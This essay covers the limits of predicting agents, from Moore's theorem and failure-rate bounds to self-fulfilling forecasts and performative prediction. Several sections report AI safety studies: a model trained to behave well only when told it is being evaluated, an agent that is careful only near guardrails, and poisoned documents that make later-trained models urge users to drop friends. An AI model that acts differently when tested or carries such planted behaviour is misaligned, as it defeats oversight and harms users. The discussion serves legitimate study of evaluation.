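This is the old problem of induction, and salt might also contain a counter and stop dissolving tomorrow. But chemists have no reason to think it does, whereas many agents do count. Trial software stops working after 30 days, and a patient man may put up with nine insults but not the tenth. Moore's theorem gives no reason to expect an agent's behaviour to change on the next occasion, but there is often some other reason to expect it.

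Moore also showed that if two boxes have at most *n* states each, and they show the same lights for every sequence of 2*n* − 1 presses from the start, they will show the same lights for every longer sequence too. A tester who knows that a box has at most two states, and can return it to its starting state, can therefore learn its behaviour completely by trying all eight sequences of three presses. With ten states, she may need to try all 524,288 sequences of 19 presses. Cleverer methods usually need fewer, but some boxes work like combination locks. A box with ten states can show a red light until somebody presses one particular sequence of ten switches, out of 1,024 possible sequences.

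So the tester needs to know a limit on the number of states and be able to restart the system. She can restart a language model but not a person. The number of states of a brain is presumably limited in some sense, but the limit is far too high to be useful.

### Ten thousand trials without a failure

Usually a forecaster doesn't need to identify the whole machine. She only wants to know how often it fails, and a long record without failures does tell her something about that. If a system fails with probability *q* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 trials is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when

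```
(1 − q)^10,000 = 0.05,   so   q ≈ 3 / 10,000 = 0.03%
```

A tester who has seen no failures in about 10,000 trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.03 per cent. At that limit, 10 million uses would produce about 3,000 failures, though there may be none. To lower the limit to one expected failure in 10 million uses, she would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

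Trials can easily fail to be independent. Suppose the 10,000 trials were really 100 prompts, each repeated 100 times, and the system nearly always responds to a given prompt in the same way. The tester then has evidence on only 100 prompts, so the upper limit on the share of prompts that cause a failure is about 3 per cent, 100 times higher than it would be for 10,000 independent trials.

The limit also applies only to uses that resemble the trials. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a simulation in which agents have to cross a grid containing patches of deadly lava. Blue guardrails always stood beside the bridge in the tests, but only half of the layouts had them in use. One agent avoided the lava with or without guardrails. Another took the safe path when it saw enough guardrails and otherwise took a short cut.

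| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful near guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Each figure comes from 100,000 runs. For the second agent, eight failures in 100,000 tests would give an upper limit of about 0.014 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Its failure rate in use was more than 3,000 times that limit. The arithmetic is correct, but the limit applies only to layouts with guardrails. More tests of the same kind would have made the tester more confident in the limit, even though it did not hold in use.

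### What can a passed test establish?

Santos-Grueiro wanted to know whether tests of behaviour can establish that an AI system is *aligned*, which here means that it would follow the intended rules in every situation and not only in the tested ones. The argument has three assumptions:

1. The tester sees behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. The system can respond to clues that it is being tested.
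3. At least two possible systems behave identically in the tested situations and differently elsewhere.

A test confined to those situations therefore cannot show which of the two systems the tester has. Different systems can pass the same test, and some of those that pass may behave badly in use.

The proof takes only a few lines and depends mostly on the third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. Like Moore's theorem, the result shows that a bad system *could* pass. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how likely a system that passes is to be bad, and the result doesn't show this.

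To make the possibility more concrete, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on roughly 1,500 examples to write "refuse" when its instructions said it was being evaluated and "comply" when they said it was in use. It chose correctly on every new request when the instructions had their original wording. When he reworded them without changing their meaning, it gave the right answer in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases and neither answer in about two thirds.

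Santos-Grueiro takes this as evidence that ordinary training doesn't reliably rule out systems that behave differently in tests. The experiment does show that someone who wants such a system can easily make one. But the training examples explicitly rewarded the switch in behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often a switch would develop unintentionally. The failure with reworded instructions also suggests that this switch would have been easy to expose. Santos-Grueiro also says that testing remains indispensable and that good behaviour in a test doesn't prove deception.

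The paper also has a more useful result, which limits how much behaviour can differ between tests and real use. A system can't treat the two differently unless something it observes differs between them. Suppose tests and real uses are equally common, and the best possible guess from everything the system observes identifies which one it is in 55 per cent of the time. Then no action can be more than 10 percentage points more common in use than in tests. If the best guess were right only 50 per cent of the time, every action would be equally common in both.

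This is a good argument for tests that closely resemble real use. However, 10 percentage points is a lot if the action is dangerous, because a tester who never saw it would still have to allow for it happening in 10 per cent of real conversations.

### The same lesson, different pupils

A developer may also train a model further after testing it, or let customers do so. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that two models can look alike on some behaviour but diverge after identical training.

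Researchers wrote 1,000 documents about Ducky, a fictional character who explains science in the style of a friendly rubber duck and also urges people to give up their human friends. The documents included encyclopedia entries, news stories and extracts from novels. The researchers trained a model on these documents mixed with ordinary web text. When people told the trained model about trouble with a friend, it never advised them to end the friendship. The original model, which hadn't seen the documents, never did either.

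The researchers then gave both models the same 1,000 examples of science questions answered in the style of a rubber duck. The examples didn't mention friendship. Both models learnt to talk like a duck, but the one that had seen the documents also began telling people to let their friendships go.

They repeated the experiment with two more characters, one of whom studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity, and with a second model. In all six combinations, the behaviour that nobody had trained directly appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of replies from the models that had read the documents. In the others it stayed at zero. (Each figure comes from 100 replies to ten questions, so a zero doesn't rule out a rate of a few per cent, but it is clearly different from 23.)

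The effect depended on the kind of training. When the researchers instead taught the first model to explain science like a schoolteacher or like Mickey Mouse, it discouraged friendships in 0 and 4 per cent of replies respectively. So a cautious developer could test several kinds of further training, see nothing worrying, and release a model that behaves badly after a customer trains it in a different way.

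Inspecting the documents might not have helped either. In another version, some documents linked the duck's style with discouraging friendships, and others linked discouraging friendships with recommending whisky as a present for classmates. No document linked the duck's style with whisky. Yet after training on the duck's style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64 per cent of replies.

In Moore's terms, the extra training is an input that the tester hadn't tried, and like one of Ashby's switches it changes what is inside the box. The two models had behaved alike on the questions the researchers asked, but a tester who thought to add one line to the prompt could have told them apart before that training. When the researchers told the model that had read about Ducky to behave like a cheerful rubber duck, it discouraged friendships in 45 per cent of replies, while the original model never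 did.

### Opening the box

Santos-Grueiro suggests two ways round the problem, the first of which is for the tester to justify stronger assumptions about the system. For example, a system that could not represent its context at all could not recognise a test and behave differently in it. Knowing this about a system would be similar to knowing that a box has only two states. But the assumption isn't reasonable for a large language model, which responds to context all the time.

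She could also examine the systems' internal activity, which could distinguish two systems that give the same answers but compute them differently. Hahm and colleagues have some evidence of this. They found a pattern of activity associated with talking like a duck and strengthened it in the model that had read the documents. At the most effective settings, the model discouraged friendships in 7 out of 10 replies. The same procedure had no such effect on the original model.

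These are the best results from many settings, each tested with only ten replies, so the 70 per cent is probably too high. The researchers also knew which behaviour to look for. When they first trained the model to stop discouraging friendships, the later duck training no longer brought out the behaviour, but that remedy also requires knowing what the problem is.

Unlike Ashby at his kitchen table, a developer has a complete copy of the model and can calculate its probabilities for any prompt. But there are too many prompts to run them all. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. Looking inside the model will help her only if it lets her draw conclusions about large groups of prompts without running each one.

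### Forecasts that come true when announced

Publishing a forecast needn't make it false, even when people react to it. Two papers showed this in 1954, one by Herbert Simon and the other by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. Even a forecaster who knows exactly how people respond to everything might worry that publication would make a forecast false. For example, if a newspaper announces that a candidate will win easily, some supporters may not bother to vote.

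Suppose a newspaper announces what share of a town will go to a festival. Thirty per cent of people will go whatever it announces, and 20 per cent will stay at home. The other half will go if the announced share is high enough, but they differ in how high it has to be, and their thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the newspaper announces a share *p*, the share who go is

```
0.3 + 0.5p
```

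| Announced | Actual |
|---|---|
| 30% | 45% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 75% |

Most announcements are wrong, but an announcement of 60 per cent comes true. The newspaper finds this figure by solving *p* = 0.3 + 0.5*p*, which gives *p* = 0.6. Mathematicians call such a value a *fixed point*.

A fixed point exists whenever the actual share changes smoothly with the announced one. The actual share can't be below 0 when the newspaper announces 0, or above 1 when it announces 1. So as the announcement rises from 0 to 1, the actual share starts at or above it and ends at or below it, and the two must be equal at some point.

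When people react abruptly to a public prediction, there may be no correct prediction to announce. Suppose 80 per cent of drivers take the bridge if the radio predicts that at most half of them will, and 20 per cent take it if the radio predicts more. Then every prediction the radio could announce would be wrong. In a large crowd whose members have different thresholds, the overall response is less likely to jump like this.

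The newspaper can know that a fixed point exists without knowing where it is. To find it, the newspaper needs the 0.3 and the 0.5, which amount to a conditional prediction about how people respond to forecasts. There may also be several fixed points. If 5 per cent of a bank's customers withdraw their money when they expect few others to do so, and 95 per cent do when they expect a run, then a forecast of either 5 per cent or 95 per cent would come true. A newspaper that knew this would in effect decide whether the bank failed by choosing which forecast to publish.

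### The man who does the opposite

One person either attends a festival or doesn't. If a forecast about that person must also be yes or no, there may be no fixed point.

Suppose the liar resents his sister's forecasts and always does the opposite of what she tells him he will do. If she says "you'll lie", for example, he tells the truth. She can't give him a correct forecast, however well she knows him.

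A predictor can still correctly predict someone who always does the opposite of what she tells him he will do. Suppose she secretly writes down that he will tell the truth, then tells him that he will lie. He tells the truth, as she predicted. He is unusually easy to predict, because "if I tell him he'll do one thing, he does the other" is a conditional prediction without exceptions. She can't truthfully tell him which he will do, even though she can know it.

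In 1965 Michael Scriven argued that a man whose strongest wish is to avoid being predicted is unpredictable in principle, even when the forecast is kept secret. Scriven granted the man's sister all the laws and facts she could want for her prediction. If she can work out from them what her brother will do, then he could have the same information and make the same calculation. He would then know her forecast without seeing it, and do something else.

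David Lewis, whose work on dispositions came much later, replied with Jane Richardson in 1966. They pointed out that calculations take time. To predict her brother, the sister has to work through his calculation, and to avoid her prediction he has to work through hers. As a simple illustration, suppose each of them needs one step more than the other takes:

```
steps she needs  =  steps he takes + 1
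steps he needs   =  steps she takes + 1
```

If an agent can take 1,000 steps, a predictor can predict him with 1,001, but he can then avoid prediction with 1,002. Each can succeed if the other's resources are fixed, but they can't both have enough, although Scriven had assumed that they could.

The reply seems right. It shows that Scriven's reason does not make anyone unpredictable to every possible predictor. But a more modest version of his point still holds: no predictor can count on predicting a rival who has the same information and can calculate for longer.

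### MacIntyre's four sources

Alasdair MacIntyre thought that unpredictability was a permanent feature of social life. In *After Virtue* (1981), he gave four reasons for this.

One limit on prediction is invention. Suppose, following an argument of Karl Popper's, that somebody in the Stone Age tries to predict the invention of the wheel. She would have to explain what a wheel is, and then she would already have invented it. Another limit is that people can't predict their own decisions while they are still making up their minds. Even if an observer could predict my decision, she could not predict the decisions she hasn't yet made herself, and those may affect what I do.

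MacIntyre's third source of unpredictability is strategy. People try to predict others while hiding their own plans, and they are usually playing several games at once with no agreed list of players. The last source is pure accident. His example is Napoleon's cold at Waterloo, which is said to have led him to leave decisions to Marshal Ney.

These limits are narrower than they may look. Someone can predict that engineers will find a cheaper battery within ten years without being able to describe it. An observer who can't predict her own decision can still predict someone else's if hers has no effect on that person. People who act strategically are hard to predict only to the extent that they succeed in hiding their plans. An accident such as the emperor catching a cold is unpredictable only to those who don't know that he has been near someone infected. MacIntyre also recognised that much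 of life is predictable. People keep to timetables, and statisticians can forecast how many will catch colds each winter.

### When a government acts on a forecast

A forecast can affect behaviour even if nobody announces it, because somebody may act on it. The economist Robert Lucas criticised other economists on this basis in 1976. They had estimated how people responded to past conditions and used the estimates to advise governments on new policies. Lucas argued that people's responses depend on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy may change the relationships on which the advice depends.

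Inflation is the standard example, and Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had already made the argument about it in the 1960s. Suppose that

```
unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)
```

with everything in per cent. Inflation has averaged 2 per cent for years, and people expect 2. In the occasional year when it reaches 4, unemployment falls to 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 4 per cent. An economist who looks at the record will see that 4 per cent inflation goes with 4 per cent unemployment. But if the government therefore keeps inflation at 4 per cent, people come to expect it, and unemployment returns to 5.

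The old pattern was real and would have kept producing good forecasts if nobody had tried to exploit it. In Woodward's terms, it wasn't invariant under a change of policy. Similarly, the sister may notice that her brother always tells the truth about money in the week after payday. If she starts saving her questions for that week, he may notice and change his behaviour.

Lucas wanted economists to base their models on things that policy doesn't change, such as people's tastes and the available technology. This is sensible if they can identify such things, but calling a model's parameters fundamental doesn't make the model stable. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer reported in 2003 that some models of the kind Lucas recommended had been less stable across changes in American monetary policy than older models based on past patterns.

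### Performative prediction

Computer scientists study the same problem in systems that make predictions automatically. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt called a prediction *performative* if using it changes the outcome being predicted.

In practice, developers often deal with changing behaviour by retraining a model on recent data. Perdomo and colleagues asked when this leads to a *stable* model, one that is the best available for the very data its own use produces. In the festival example, retraining means announcing last year's actual share. If the newspaper starts at 30 per cent, its announcements run

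```
30%,  45%,  52.5%,  56.25%, ...
```

and the distance from 60 per cent halves each year. So the newspaper would get there without knowing the formula. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way if the outcomes don't react too strongly to the predictions, given certain conditions on how the model's errors are scored.

When people react strongly to predictions, retraining can make the predictions less accurate. Suppose people avoid a beach that they expect to be crowded, and the share who go is 1.4 − 1.5*p*, limited to between 0 and 1, where *p* is the announced share. An announcement of 56 per cent would come true. But a newspaper that starts at 60 per cent and then announces the previous week's attendance will announce 50, 65, 42.5 and then about 76 per cent. It will soon alternate between announcing 0 and 100 per cent, and be wrong every week.

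A stable forecast also isn't necessarily the one with the smallest error. Suppose the newspaper's editor scores the festival forecast person by person, with 1 for going and 0 for staying at home, and takes the average squared difference from the announced share. For the correct forecast of 60 per cent, the error is

```
0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24
```

If the newspaper announces that everybody will go, 80 per cent do, and the error is

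```
0.8 × (1 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0 − 1)² = 0.20
```

The false announcement gets the better score because it makes people behave more alike, which makes them easier to predict. Anyone who rewards a forecaster only for small errors may therefore be rewarding it for influencing people. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the stable forecast and the one with the smallest error are close if the reactions are weak enough. John Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic showed in 2021 that in other cases they can be far apart.

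Researchers have to measure how strongly people react, and sometimes people hardly react at all. Schools in Wisconsin have used a system for about a decade that predicts which pupils are likely to drop out, so that teachers can help them. If the help worked well, many of the predictions should have turned out false. In 2023 Perdomo and colleagues reported that the system ranked pupils accurately by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but they couldn't rule out that it had made no difference.

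Language models can encounter forecasts about themselves too, because developers train them on text that includes discussion of AI. Hahm and colleagues cite research by Cameron Tice and others, who found that training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems can change its later behaviour. One published forecast would be a tiny part of a large model's training text, so such an effect probably depends on many people writing much the same thing.
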